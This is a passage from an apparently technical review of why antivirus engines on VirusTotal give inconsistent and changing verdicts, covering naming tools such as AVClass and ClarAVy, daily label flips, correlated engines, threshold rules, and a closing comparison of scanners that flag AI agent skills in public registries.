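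The "two of ten" apps show much more agreement than the hand-verified ones (0.75 against 0.41), but this is weak evidence that the rule finds malware more reliably. The rule uses fewer engines and keeps only apps that at least two of them flag. Hurier and colleagues warn that selecting engines can raise synchronicity artificially. Exclusivity is zero because the rule drops apps flagged by only one engine.

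More than 210,000 apps were flagged by only one engine. These flags could be false alarms or correct detections of new malware that the other engines missed, and the verdicts alone are not enough to determine which. For each of the 21 most active engines, less than 16% of its flags were on apps that no other engine flagged. The highest shares came from engines that flagged relatively few apps. Such an engine could specialize in malware that others miss or simply be inaccurate, and the only way to find out is to independently check the apps it alone flagged.

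### Different names for the same file

Even when engines agree that a file is malicious, their labels rarely match. Avira labeled one Windows file "PUA/Firseria.Gen", BitDefender labeled it "Gen:Adware.Solimba.1", and AVG labeled it "Outbrowse.Q". Firseria and Solimba are two names for the same family. The other parts of a label may give the type of program, the operating system, the rule that matched, or a variant number.

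Mohaisen and Alrawi found that an antivirus engine used an average of 139 different labels for a single malware family. McAfee used 2,248 labels for the 3,458 samples of a family called Avzhan. The average engine correctly named only 26% of the samples of Zeus, one of the best-known families, and 6% of the JKDDoS samples. But for each of these two families, at least one of the 48 engines correctly named more than 95% of the samples, and Symantec, Microsoft and PCTools each correctly named more than 80% of the JKDDoS samples. A simple vote on names could therefore miss a correct name that only a few engines gave.

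Hurier and colleagues use five further measures for labels, also from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Meaning | Any engine | Two of ten | Hand-verified |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniformity | How evenly detections spread across the labels | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Genericity | How often engines reuse labels for several apps | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Divergence | How many different labels an app gets, relative to its flags | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
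| Consensuality | Share of engines flagging an app that use its most common label | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Resemblance | Average similarity in spelling between an app's labels | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Apps that more engines flagged as malicious had less consistent names. In the "two of ten" set, nearly every engine that flagged an app gave it a label that no other engine used. But all these measures except resemblance count any difference in the text as disagreement, even a different variant number after the same family name, so they overstate how much engines disagree about what a file is.

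Some differences between vendors' malware names remain after spelling and punctuation are standardised. *Finding non-trivial malware naming inconsistencies* (Maggi, Bellini and colleagues, 2011) looked for these across four vendors and about 98,800 samples. A list of equivalent names is enough when one vendor uses "Zeus" and another uses "Zbot", but no list can translate between vendors that group files into families differently. For example, one vendor might put files A and B in one family and C in another, while a second vendor groups B with C.

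### Extracting a common name

Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues (2016), in *AVCLASS*, built a tool that reduces a file's labels to one family name. It works in these steps:

1. Remove duplicate labels. Vendors format labels so differently that two identical ones very likely mean that one engine copied the other, or that both belong to one company.
2. Cut off endings that are known to be useless, and split the rest into words.
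3. Discard very short words and generic ones such as "trojan" or "adware". The tool learns generic words from files of known family, by finding words that occur in more than eight families.
4. Replace aliases with a single name. The tool treats one name as an alias of another if the two occur together in more than 94% of the files where the first occurs.
5. Count how many engines use each remaining word, drop words that only one engine uses, and choose the most common.

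The last step is a plurality vote, in which the name with the most votes wins even without a majority. In the example with Avira, BitDefender and AVG, the tool started with ten labels and dropped Emsisoft's because it was a duplicate of BitDefender's. Three of the remaining labels contained "Solimba", two "Firseria" and two "Outbrowse". After the tool merged Solimba into its alias Firseria, Firseria won by five votes to two.

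AVClass is more likely to find a family name for a sample when it uses more antivirus engines. In a collection of 7.25 million samples, it found no family name for 19% when it used every available engine, 51% when it used ten, and 78% when it used four.

Sebastián and colleagues tested AVClass on five collections of files whose families were already known, measuring whether it grouped the files correctly regardless of the names it gave the groups. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 62 to 94 out of 100. The top score came from a collection whose reference families were themselves based on antivirus labels, so that test partly checked the engines against themselves. The lowest score was largely due to a missing alias for a family that made up 59% of the files, and adding the alias by hand raised the score by 18 points.

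*MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) is a harder test of the names. It contains 3,095 Windows samples from 454 families, with family names taken from experts' published analyses. AVClass named only 47% of the samples correctly. A later comparison on the same collection found that it named 51% to 54% correctly, depending on its settings.

Labels contain more than family names. *AVCLASS2* (Sebastián and Caballero, 2020) extended AVClass to extract tags for a file's class (such as worm or ransomware), its behaviour and its technical properties. One word can produce several tags, so "ircbot" becomes "irc" and "bot". One tag can also imply another. AVClass would have discarded "worm" as generic, but AVClass2 also counts it towards the tag "selfpropagate", since worms spread by definition. If one engine labels a file as a worm and another labels it as self-spreading, both count towards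 that tag.

Sebastián and Caballero ran AVClass2 on 42.5 million samples. Among tagged samples with at least four flags, 94% received a class, 83% a known family and 75% a behaviour. They left out "trojan", which would have applied to 86% of samples, because vendors now use it for anything without a more specific class. Translating between skill scanners' names for risks raises similar problems.

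### What ClarAVy changed

ClarAVy, which combines family names with an adapted form of Dawid and Skene's model, also parses labels in more detail than AVClass. AVClass applies nearly the same rules to every vendor's labels, whereas ClarAVy has 934 handwritten rules for the formats of 103 antivirus products. For example, its rule for the format of "Exploit:Win32/MS08067.xyz" identifies "MS08067" as a software vulnerability, not a family. ClarAVy also ignores known placeholders such as McAfee's "Artemis", which vendors use when they have no specific name.

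ClarAVy is also stricter about aliases. If a rare name nearly always occurs with a common one, AVClass merges them, even if the common name usually occurs without the rare one. ClarAVy requires each name to occur with the other in more than 95% of cases, unless their spellings are similar. When Joyce and colleagues ran AVClass's alias finder on about 40 million reports, it produced 4,117 new pairs. At least 46% were wrong because one of the two "names" was only a meaningless ending.

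ClarAVy was right 64% of the time on the MOTIF collection and 57% on MalPedia, compared with 54% and 44% for AVClass. ClarAVy also gives each name a confidence score. On MOTIF, names with a score of at least 70% were right about 90% of the time. A collection built only from those names would favour files that engines already cover well, and so underrepresent difficult malware.

Many of the remaining errors are near misses. For example, ClarAVy wrongly named 168 MalPedia files as Zeus, but 133 of them belonged to families built from Zeus's source code. That answer could still be useful to someone who wants to know roughly what such a file does, but not to someone who needs the exact family.

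### Recognising an engine by its labels

In *On the uniqueness of AntiVirus labels*, Botacin tested whether a label's wording reveals which engine produced it. The data were 720,000 labels, 10,000 from each of 72 engines, for 667 Windows samples over the years 2006 to 2020. Botacin split the labels into words, removed punctuation, and trained a classifier to match labels to engines.

With up to about 12 engines and a few hundred labels from each, the classifier identified the engines without error. With all 72 engines, it perfectly separated about 80% of them in the smallest tests and about half in the largest, where engines shared more labels. Fewer than 100 labels were usually enough to identify an engine with 99% confidence.

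So vendors are still far from a common vocabulary, although they have had a naming convention, CARO, since 1991. According to Botacin, most follow its basic layout but add heavily to it. Verdicts with different wording may still not be independent, because two engines could receive the same warning from a shared source and each label it in its own format.

Avast and AVG combined their engines around 2016, and a classifier trained on AVG's labels up to that year classified all of Avast's later labels as AVG's. Engines that were independent one year may therefore be duplicates the next. On Linux malware, the classifier could not always tell even two engines apart. Botacin suggests this is because many Linux samples are exploits, which several engines describe the same way.

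### Why engines disagree

Vendors differ over what they count as malicious, and many files fall into the disputed category. AVClass2 tagged 46% of its 42.5 million samples as "grayware", which covers adware and other unwanted programs. For the Firseria file, Kaspersky's label began with "not-virus", K7's with "Unwanted-Program" and Agnitum's with "Trojan", but a simple count of flags would count all three equally. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Should You Consider Adware as Malware in Your Study?* that engines have no consensus on what information a label should specify. If a researcher removes files labelled "adware", which files are removed therefore depends on which engines use that word.

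Engines also detect malware in different ways. One may recognise a file from an exact signature, while another applies a heuristic, a general rule about suspicious features or behaviour. Heuristics can catch variants that have no signature yet, but they often give only a generic name. The same engine can change its name for a malware family when it starts to detect new variants by behaviour. Vendors also balance missed malware against false alarms differently, so two engines could find the same warning signs and still reach different verdicts.

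Some engines agree because they share an owner, use a licensed engine or copy another engine's results. But products from the same company can still disagree. Sebastián and colleagues found that McAfee's two engines on VirusTotal often copied each other's labels, as did Trend Micro's, but that their detections often differed. Different settings could plausibly explain the differences, though none of these comparisons changed an engine's settings to test this.

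Verdicts also depend on when a file is scanned. Engines add signatures for files that others already flag, so malware that people have submitted to VirusTotal repeatedly tends to have more flags and more consistent names. Mohaisen and Alrawi's samples had been accumulating since mid-2011, which probably made the engines look better than they would have on new malware. You can't tell from a single scan whether a lone flag is an early warning that other engines will later confirm or an error that the vendor will later withdraw. For this reason, studies such as *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) track how verdicts change over time.

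## Antivirus verdicts followed day by day

The same file can get different verdicts on VirusTotal a week apart, because vendors update their engines and VirusTotal changes which engines it runs. Researchers have mostly ignored this. Zhu and colleagues found 115 conference papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. In 104 of them, the researchers took only one snapshot of the results. In the other 11, they allowed for changes by waiting from ten days to more than two years before using the verdicts, or by scanning their files several times.

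Of the 93 papers that clearly described how they used the verdicts, 82 applied a threshold rule:

| A file counts as malicious if flagged by | Papers |
|---|---:|
| At least 1 engine | 50 |
| At least 2, 3 or 4 engines | 9 |
| At least 5 engines, or a higher number | 15 |
| A set share of engines, below half | 4 |
| A set share of engines, half or more | 4 |

Ten papers relied on engines that the researchers had picked for their reputation, without a clear criterion. One paper trusted five engines, only two of which were on another paper's list of ten.

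*Maat* gives an example of how a single snapshot can mislead. One app in a published collection of Android apps was labelled harmless because no engine flagged it in 2013. When it was scanned again in 2018, 17 engines flagged it, and by April 2019 about ten did. The app was a version of known adware. A researcher who required only one flag to call an app malicious would have called this one harmless in 2013 and malicious in 2018, while one who required flags from half of the engines would have called it harmless every time.

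### Rescanning the same files every day

To measure such changes, Zhu and colleagues rescanned 14,423 Windows programs every day from 31 August 2018 to 30 September 2019. All the files were new to VirusTotal on the first day. About half had at least one flag that day, and the rest had none. The analysis covered about 342 million verdicts from 65 engines, with 18 of the 396 days lost to technical failures. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, released the daily verdicts as a public dataset called VTSet.

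Nobody knew which of the 14,423 files were malicious. To measure accuracy, the team made another 356 files whose nature they did know:

- **Malicious (120):** variants of four ransomware programs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. The team disguised them with two obfuscation tools, which rewrite a program so that it is hard to analyse, and then ran each one to confirm that it still did harm.
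- **Harmless and obfuscated (80):** variants of a sorting program and a text editor, disguised with the same two tools.
- **Harmless and ordinary (156):** programs compiled from open-source code without any disguise.

Legitimate companies also obfuscate software, for example to protect their copyright or a payment function. An engine that treats obfuscation itself as proof of malice will therefore raise false alarms. The 80 harmless obfuscated files test for such false alarms.

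### Label flips

A label flip is a change in one engine's verdict on an unchanged file between two scans, here a day apart. Zhu and colleagues counted 2,571,809 flips, less than 1% of all day-to-day comparisons. The flips were very unevenly spread. Nearly half of the files had fewer than ten flips over the whole period, while files with any flips averaged almost 200. Three engines (AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE) produced about 35% of all flips. Avast-Mobile was the only engine that never flipped, and it called every file harmless.

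Most flips reversed almost at once. An engine might flag a file for a single day, or stop flagging it for a single day. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern a hazard, after the term for a brief glitch in a digital circuit. Hazard flips, the flips within these patterns, made up 1,760,484 of the total, or 68%. Some engines alternated for longer, in one case for 19 days. A user can find most hazards by scanning a file on three consecutive days and discarding a verdict that differs from those before and after it.

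VirusTotal's reports usually give an engine's version number and the date of its last update. Zhu and colleagues used these to sort the flips by likely cause:

| What changed between the two scans | Share of flips |
|---|---:|
| The engine had a newer update | 67% |
| The second scan used an older update, or a different version with the same update date | 3% |
| Nothing: same version and same update date | 15% |
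| Unknown, because the report lacked the information | 15% |

Most updates left the version number unchanged, so a user who checked only that number would miss them. The 67% figure may overstate how many flips the updates caused, because VirusTotal updates its engines daily and a flip will often follow an update even if something else caused it.

The 3% probably occur because VirusTotal uses many servers, which do not all receive an update at the same time. On day 175, for example, CrowdStrike's verdict changed on 3,739 files and changed back a day later. VirusTotal had scanned most of these files with an engine updated in 2019 on that day, but with one updated in 2018 on the days before and after. Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation for the 15% of flips in which nothing had changed. Requesting the same result from VirusTotal several times removed very few flips.

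### Why waiting does not settle the engines

Zhu and colleagues tested whether engines' verdicts on a new file settle within a few weeks, and found that for most files they do not. They counted the files on which no engine changed its verdict again before the end of the study. These made up 9.4% of files on the first day and still less than 10% after almost six months. The 9.4% were the 1,352 files that no engine ever flagged. Kantchelian and colleagues, whose 2015 model weights engines by their estimated accuracy, had assumed that verdicts settle after four weeks.

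The share of stable files jumped to 20% on day 176, just after CrowdStrike's one-day glitch, and rose quickly again from about day 350, when few days remained in which a flip could occur. The standard is strict because one flip by any of the 65 engines disqualifies a file. But even without the 15 engines that flipped most, only 43% of files were stable from the first day, so the problem was not limited to a few erratic engines. To reach 88%, Zhu and colleagues had to discard all but the five steadiest engines, one of which was Avast-Mobile. With all 65 engines, removing hazards raised the share from 9.4% to 37%, but the files still did not settle much faster after that.

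Of the files without flags on the first day, 81% received at least one over the following year. About two thirds of those files had flags only during hazards, so their flags disappeared almost immediately.

The engines detected more of the known malware on the last day of scanning than on the first, about three months earlier. A later scan may therefore be more accurate, even if individual engines are still changing their verdicts.

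### Why a threshold of two is steadier than one

A threshold rule can give a steady answer while the engines beneath it keep changing. If 20 engines flag a file one day and 23 the next, every threshold up to 20 gives the same result on both days. The combined label changes only when the number of flags crosses the threshold. Zhu and colleagues tested how often this happened over the 396 days:

| Flags required | Always harmless | Label changed | Always malicious |
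|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.4% | 41.6% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 3.1% | 48.6% |
| 40 | 53.3% | 30.2% | 16.5% |

With a threshold of one, a glitch in one engine changes the combined label of a file that no other engine flags. Removing hazards reduced the share of labels that changed from 41.6% to 14.3%. Raising the threshold to two reduced it to 3.1%, without repeated scanning. Yet a threshold of one was the most common choice in the survey.

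Very high thresholds are unstable for a similar reason. Many malicious-looking files have about 40 or 50 flags, so small changes in the count move them across the threshold. With a threshold of 50, the label changed on 45% of files. Zhu and colleagues recommend a threshold between 2 and 39 for stability, but the share of files whose labels change stays below 10% only for thresholds from 2 to 31.

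None of this shows that the combined label is right. Avast-Mobile's verdicts were perfectly stable and would have missed every malicious file in the collection. *Maat* describes a ransomware version of K-9 Mail, an open-source email app, that a student had made. No engine flagged it over about three years of repeated scans, so any threshold would have labeled it benign every time.

### Accuracy on files of known nature

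The 356 files made for the purpose allow a direct test. The engines raised almost no false alarms on the ordinary harmless programs. Any threshold from 2 to 15 then gave high precision and high recall, so a user could choose one that was stable and accurate.

Engines had much more trouble with obfuscated files. By the last day, about 75% of engines caught nearly all of the malware disguised with one of the two tools, but only 25% did so for the other. About three quarters of the engines also raised false alarms on harmless files disguised with the same tools, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of those files. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these engines rely heavily on the obfuscation and do not closely analyse what the program does.

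When the test included obfuscated harmless files, only thresholds between about 45 and 55 achieved 95% precision while still catching half of the malware. The combined label is least stable in that range. Zhu and colleagues suggest relying on engines that handle obfuscation well, such as Kaspersky, Jiangmin and Zillya, which caught most of the malware with relatively few false alarms.

The 95% precision also depends on the mix of files, which in this part of the test was 120 malicious and 80 harmless. Catching half of the malicious files at that precision implies a false positive rate of about 4%. If 1% of files were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%, assuming all the harmless files were obfuscated.

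The malware came from only four ransomware programs, so the results are weak evidence of how engines handle spyware or adware. The originals were also well known, with at least 49 of the 65 engines flagging each one before the team disguised it. The test therefore measures how well engines recognise known ransomware in disguise, a narrower skill than recognising new malware.

### Engines whose verdicts change together

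Threshold rules count each engine as a separate vote. To test whether the votes really are separate, Zhu and colleagues compared the engines' verdicts over time:

1. Divide an engine's daily verdicts on a file into periods of seven days.
2. For each period, record the number of flips in each direction and the longest runs of "harmless" and "malicious" verdicts.
3. Compare these records for two engines on the same file, and average the similarity over all files.
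4. Group the engines with the highest similarity.

This method treats two engines that flag a file one day apart as more similar than two that flag it a month apart.

At the strictest setting, 16 of the 65 engines fell into five groups:

- GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan
- Microsoft, McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition and Cyren
- Kaspersky and ZoneAlarm
- Avast and AVG
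- K7AntiVirus and K7GW

A typical pair had nearly identical records on 98% of files in the group of six and 97% in the group of four. Common ownership or shared technology explains the three pairs (ZoneAlarm, for instance, uses Kaspersky's engine), but it does not explain why Microsoft's verdicts match those of McAfee and Cyren, which are separate companies.

Highly similar verdicts alone do not prove a connection between engines, but identical timing is better evidence. On one file, five of the six engines in the group repeatedly changed their verdicts on the same days. Independent analysis would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

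If one shared signature causes a false alarm in all six engines in the group, the file gets six flags and meets any threshold up to six. Zhu and colleagues advise treating such engines as redundant votes and giving them less weight. The models of Kantchelian and colleagues and of Du and colleagues assume that engines make errors independently, and Zhu and colleagues' results contradict that assumption.

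### Engines that follow other engines

Some engines may also copy others after a delay. Zhu and colleagues counted how often one engine flipped its verdict and another flipped in the same direction within the next seven days. They divided this count by the first engine's total flips to get an influence score. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit followed many other engines, while Ikarus had the most influence on flips from harmless to malicious. No engine strongly influenced all the rest.

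These scores can arise partly by chance. An engine that flips constantly will often flip soon after another one, and AegisLab and F-Secure had the most flips. Chance doesn't explain as well why particular engines followed different leaders. For example, only AegisLab was highly influenced by Microsoft, and only Comodo by Cylance and Qihoo-360. Even then, both engines may rely on the same outside blacklist, with the follower slower to respond to it, rather than one copying the other.

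A second measure counted flips to a verdict that another engine had already held for at least seven days. Influence of this kind was weak overall, but stronger for flips from harmless to malicious. Engines seem to withdraw a malicious verdict more often after another engine has just withdrawn its own than after another has long labelled the file harmless.

The team repeated part of the study on 2,071 new Android apps over 46 days. Hazard flips were again the majority, at 61%, and five of the engines in the group of six still matched closely. But individual engines behaved differently. Microsoft, which was not among the three most changeable engines on Windows files, produced 41% of the flips on Android apps. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit, the main followers on Windows files, became influential there. A ranking of engines for one type of file may therefore be misleading for another.

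### The record of "reputable" engines

Zhu and colleagues collected nine engines from papers that had hand-picked engines for Windows malware: Kaspersky, Symantec, AVG, F-Secure, Ikarus, McAfee, Microsoft, ESET-NOD32 and Sophos. When any one of the nine was enough to label a file malicious, the combined label changed on only 1.8% of files, compared with 41.6% under the same rule with all 65 engines. Using fewer engines leaves fewer chances for a glitch, and most of these nine were also steadier than average.

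The exception was F-Secure, which had the second-highest number of flips, often followed other engines and had mediocre accuracy. McAfee and Microsoft belonged to the same closely matched group, so a researcher who trusted both would often count one verdict twice.

Reputation was a poor guide to accuracy on obfuscated files. AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec caught most of the obfuscated malware but also flagged most of the obfuscated harmless files. Kaspersky did much better, as did Jiangmin and Zillya, which were not on the list of nine. When obfuscated harmless files were included, no threshold on the nine engines gave precision above 90% without missing about half of the malware. With ordinary harmless files, a threshold of one or two flags worked well, but requiring all nine engines to flag a file again missed half of the malware.

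### Online engines and desktop products

The engine a company supplies to VirusTotal can differ from the product it sells, and VirusTotal lets the company choose the engine's settings. Zhu and colleagues installed desktop products from 36 vendors on separate virtual machines without an internet connection, then scanned the files already known to be malicious or benign on four different days.

Every vendor's online engine and desktop product gave different verdicts on some files. On average, the verdicts differed for 25% to 29% of the disguised malware and 23% of the disguised harmless files, but they never differed for the ordinary harmless files. The largest differences were for ZoneAlarm, Tencent and Qihoo-360, whose online engines caught most of the malware disguised with one tool, while their desktop products caught none of it.

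The online engines were generally more aggressive than the desktop products. Recall was higher online for 25 of the 36 vendors, and precision was higher on the desktop for 26. A desktop product may need to contact its maker's servers to work fully, so the team repeated the test with an internet connection. The results for 13 products moved closer to those of the online engines, but the general difference remained.

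A vendor's engine on VirusTotal can also miss malware that the vendor's own product catches. Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, noticed that BitDefender's engine on VirusTotal flagged none of the malicious Android apps in two small collections. The engine was a version designed for old Windows malware. BitDefender's own Android app caught more than half of the malicious apps in the older collection, two of the ten in the newer one, and seven of another ten from a separate source. A user reading VirusTotal's report would think BitDefender had examined these apps and found nothing wrong, when VirusTotal had used an engine unsuited to Android malware.

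### When engines drop out of the report

A threshold can also fail because VirusTotal changes the set of engines in a file's report. Salem studied this with two collections of 100 Android apps, all analysed by hand. The older collection had 24 malicious apps, and the newer one had 10 and consisted of apps developed in 2019. Salem rescanned both every two weeks from July to November 2019.

On 27 September, a threshold of four flags caught eight of the ten malicious apps in the newer collection, but six weeks later it caught only six. It raised no false alarms on either date. Salem measures accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than random. The coefficient fell from 0.89 to 0.76 over the six weeks.

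The drop came from two apps. One went from five flags in September to three by November, because ESET-NOD32, Fortinet and Ikarus disappeared from its report and Cyren started to flag it. The other went from six flags to one, because the same three engines and Yandex disappeared and Cyren withdrew its flag. The two apps therefore lost seven correct flags from engines that had not reversed their verdicts. During the same weeks, VirusTotal added Ikarus or Fortinet to the reports of three other malicious apps. Salem could not find a reason for these changes.

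The drop in accuracy is a rough estimate because it is based on only ten malicious apps, but it is clear from the reports that the drop occurs because a rule that counts flags treats a missing engine as one that found nothing. Koc and colleagues' data on ClawHub's scanners has the same weakness.

Older malware is less vulnerable to this because it usually has more flags than the threshold requires. The malicious apps in Salem's older collection had 15 to 20 flags on average, compared with about seven in the newer one. Thresholds from three to six worked best across both collections. A threshold of half the engines missed many new malicious apps, while a threshold of one caused false alarms. For example, Tencent's engine consistently flagged apps made with App Inventor, a tool that lets people without technical training build Android apps.

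Using only hand-picked engines did not solve the problem. One rule called an app malicious if at least two of ten well-known engines flagged it. On the newer apps, the rule's coefficient fell from just above 0.3 at the end of August to almost 0 two weeks later, then rose to about 0.45 two weeks after that. Results could therefore depend heavily on the fortnight in which a researcher scanned the apps.

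Salem's remedy is to choose the threshold again before each use:

1. Collect apps whose true nature is known, including recent malware.
2. Have VirusTotal rescan all of them, and download the new reports.
3. Try every threshold from 1 to 60.
4. Use the threshold that gives the most accurate labels.

The first step can go wrong if the known malware is old, because old malware will have many flags and the best threshold for it will be too high for new malware. In *Maat*, this procedure produced thresholds of 10 to 13 on a large collection of older apps, and these performed badly on the apps from 2019. Rescanning is also slow, since VirusTotal does it only on request and limits daily requests.

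### How Maat replaces the threshold

Salem and two colleagues built *Maat* to learn a rule from the reports instead of counting flags. They trained it on 24,553 malicious Android apps and 24,162 harmless ones, with reports gathered from 2018 onwards. It works as follows:

1. Find the engines that label at least 90% of the apps correctly, averaged over several scan dates. There were 18.
2. Find the engines that keep the same verdict on an app at least 90% of the time. There were 44, of which 16 were also on the first list.
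3. Turn each report into a set of numbers. One version uses the 16 engines' verdicts, the number of flags, the age of the report, the permissions the app requests and other details. A simpler version uses only the verdicts of all the engines, with separate codes for "flagged", "not flagged" and "missing".
4. Optionally, keep only the most informative of these numbers.
5. Train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as whether more than a certain number of engines flagged the app.

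The simpler version performed better. When it used only the most informative engines, its accuracy on the two hand-checked collections stayed nearly constant from July to November 2019. With a few exceptions, Maat's rules performed nearly as well as the best threshold for each date, which a researcher could find only by already knowing the correct labels. Detectors trained on Maat's labels also classified new apps better than detectors trained on threshold labels.

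The more elaborate version often did badly on new apps. Some of its trees checked only one feature, such as whether VirusTotal had tagged the app as using GPS, though many harmless apps use GPS. Others relied on one engine and failed if VirusTotal left that engine out. One forest learned to label certain apps malicious when an engine named Babable was missing from the report. That happened to give the right answer on the test apps, but an engine's absence is not evidence of what an app does.

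The training collection also made the task easier than it would be in practice. It included only malicious apps that at least half of the engines had flagged and harmless apps that none had flagged, which left out the difficult cases in between. The labels came partly from the same engines that Maat was judging.

Another weakness of the 90% standard for a correct engine is that it depends on the mix of apps. In the 2019 collection, 90 of the 100 apps were harmless, so an engine that flagged nothing would pass. BitDefender's engine passed there without catching any of the malicious apps. Only 12 engines passed on the large malware-only collection. Five passed in all four collections that contained malware: ESET-NOD32, Fortinet, Ikarus, McAfee and SymantecMobileInsight. Three of these five were the engines that disappeared from the reports in Salem's example, so choosing accurate engines doesn't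 protect a user from missing results.

### A different pattern for web addresses

VirusTotal also checks web addresses, using a different set of scanners. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, tested 68 of these scanners on phishing sites, which imitate a real organisation's site to steal passwords or other personal details. For the main experiment, they built 36 sites, half copying PayPal's login page and half that of the IRS, the US tax agency. They used long random strings as addresses so that nobody would visit by accident.

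The team used VirusTotal to scan each site twice a week for four weeks. In the second week, they also submitted each site directly to one of 18 vendors that offer their own public scanner. In the third week, they replaced the phishing page with a blank one, and in the fourth, they submitted the site to the same vendor again.

Only 15 of the 68 scanners ever flagged any of the sites, and the best caught 26 of the 36. At least ten scanners flagged every PayPal site in the first week, but none flagged an IRS site until the team had submitted the addresses directly to vendors. Peng and colleagues suggest that the scanners may be better at detecting fake PayPal pages because these are far more common. Attackers could also disguise a site effectively by changing the page's images or code, but not by shortening its link, which the scanners could follow.

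A single snapshot was even less reliable for web addresses than for files. VirusTotal did not show a scanner's new result until somebody requested another scan of the same address. For example, some scanners detected the PayPal sites on the first day, but VirusTotal kept reporting them as harmless until the second scan, on the fourth day. In a separate test with only one scan, the reported verdicts never changed during the four weeks. A user therefore had to request a second scan to see the results of the first.

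Peng and colleagues also list nine cases, from eight vendors, in which the vendor's own scanner flagged a site that its VirusTotal version had labeled harmless. In eight of the nine, VirusTotal still showed "harmless" at the next check. Google Safe Browsing, for example, flagged both a PayPal site and an IRS site when queried directly, but neither through VirusTotal. With Windows files, however, most vendors' engines caught more on VirusTotal than on the desktop.

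A web address with one flag on VirusTotal may deserve more concern than a file with one flag. Zhu and colleagues found that a lone flag on a file was often a glitch that disappeared the next day, while Peng and colleagues found that even obvious phishing sites could go a week without a flag. But Peng and colleagues' test did not include a set of ordinary, harmless websites, so it can't show how often a lone flag on a web address is a false alarm.

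## How often scanners flag the same skills in public registries

Two studies from 2026 counted how often several scanners flag the same skill. Koc and colleagues compared ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills. *Context Matters*, by Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. In both studies, most of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. This surprised OpenClaw, which had assumed that the results of ClawHub's scanners would mostly overlap.

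Some of the low overlap on ClawHub was unavoidable because SkillSpector flagged about half of the registry, while VirusTotal and static analysis each flagged less than a tenth. The explanation for the rest differs between pairs of scanners.

### Three scanners on ClawHub

In the snapshot of 31 May 2026, the three scanners raised flags at very different rates:

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged by this scanner alone |
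|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.75% | 1,821 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.57% | 805 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.71% | 26,527 |

Static analysis was seldom alone. Another scanner, nearly always SkillSpector, also flagged 82% of the skills that it flagged. For VirusTotal the figure was 65%, and for SkillSpector only 19%. The full set of combinations was:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
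|---|---:|---:|
| None | 31,853 | 47.22% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.33% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.70% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.19% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,043 | 4.51% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 | 4.18% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.17% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

A threshold rule would therefore give very different results depending on the number of flags it required:

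| Flags required | Skills | Share of all skills | Share of flagged skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1 | 35,600 | 52.8% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 6,447 | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| All 3 | 468 | 0.69% | 1.31% |

Koc and colleagues emphasise that 81.9% of flagged skills had only one flag. This is less striking given how many flags each scanner raised. VirusTotal and static analysis raised 9,659 flags between them, so even if each had fallen on a different skill that SkillSpector also flagged, 71% of flagged skills would still have had only one flag. If the three scanners had flagged skills at random, at the same rates, about 87% would have had only one. Koc and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their counts.

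SkillSpector's high rate partly depends on what counts as a flag. In the snapshot, its middle rating of "caution" was enough. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, collected ClawHub's audit reports in a later crawl of 85,130 skills and counted findings at several levels:

| Result | SkillSpector | A.I.G |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one finding of low severity or above | 91.4% | 55.2% |
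| At least one finding of high severity or above | 50.4% | 28.0% |
| Advice not to install | 45.8% | No such advice |

SkillSpector flags 46% or 91% of the registry, depending on the cutoff, and its overlap with any other scanner would also change with the cutoff. Yang and colleagues also list two registries, SkillsMP and skills.rest, that run no scanner.

### How much overlap was possible

Koc and colleagues write that any two scanners agree "only slightly more than chance would predict", and the values of Cohen's kappa are close to zero. But SkillSpector's much higher flagging rate limits how high kappa can be for two of the three pairs. The table below therefore adds the number of skills that both scanners would flag by chance and the highest kappa possible at their flagging rates. Neither Koc and colleagues nor OpenClaw published these two columns, which are calculated from the published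 counts.

| Pair | Both flag | Expected by chance | Jaccard overlap | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.14 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 0.094 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.91 |

Static analysis flagged 0.0657 of skills and SkillSpector flagged 0.487. By the formula given earlier, the highest possible kappa at those rates is 2 × 0.0657 × 0.513 ÷ (0.487 + 0.0657 − 0.064), or about 0.14. Their actual kappa of 0.082 is about 60% of that. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so "barely above chance" is a poor description of this pair. Most of their disagreement is over some 29,000 skills that SkillSpector flagged and static analysis did not.

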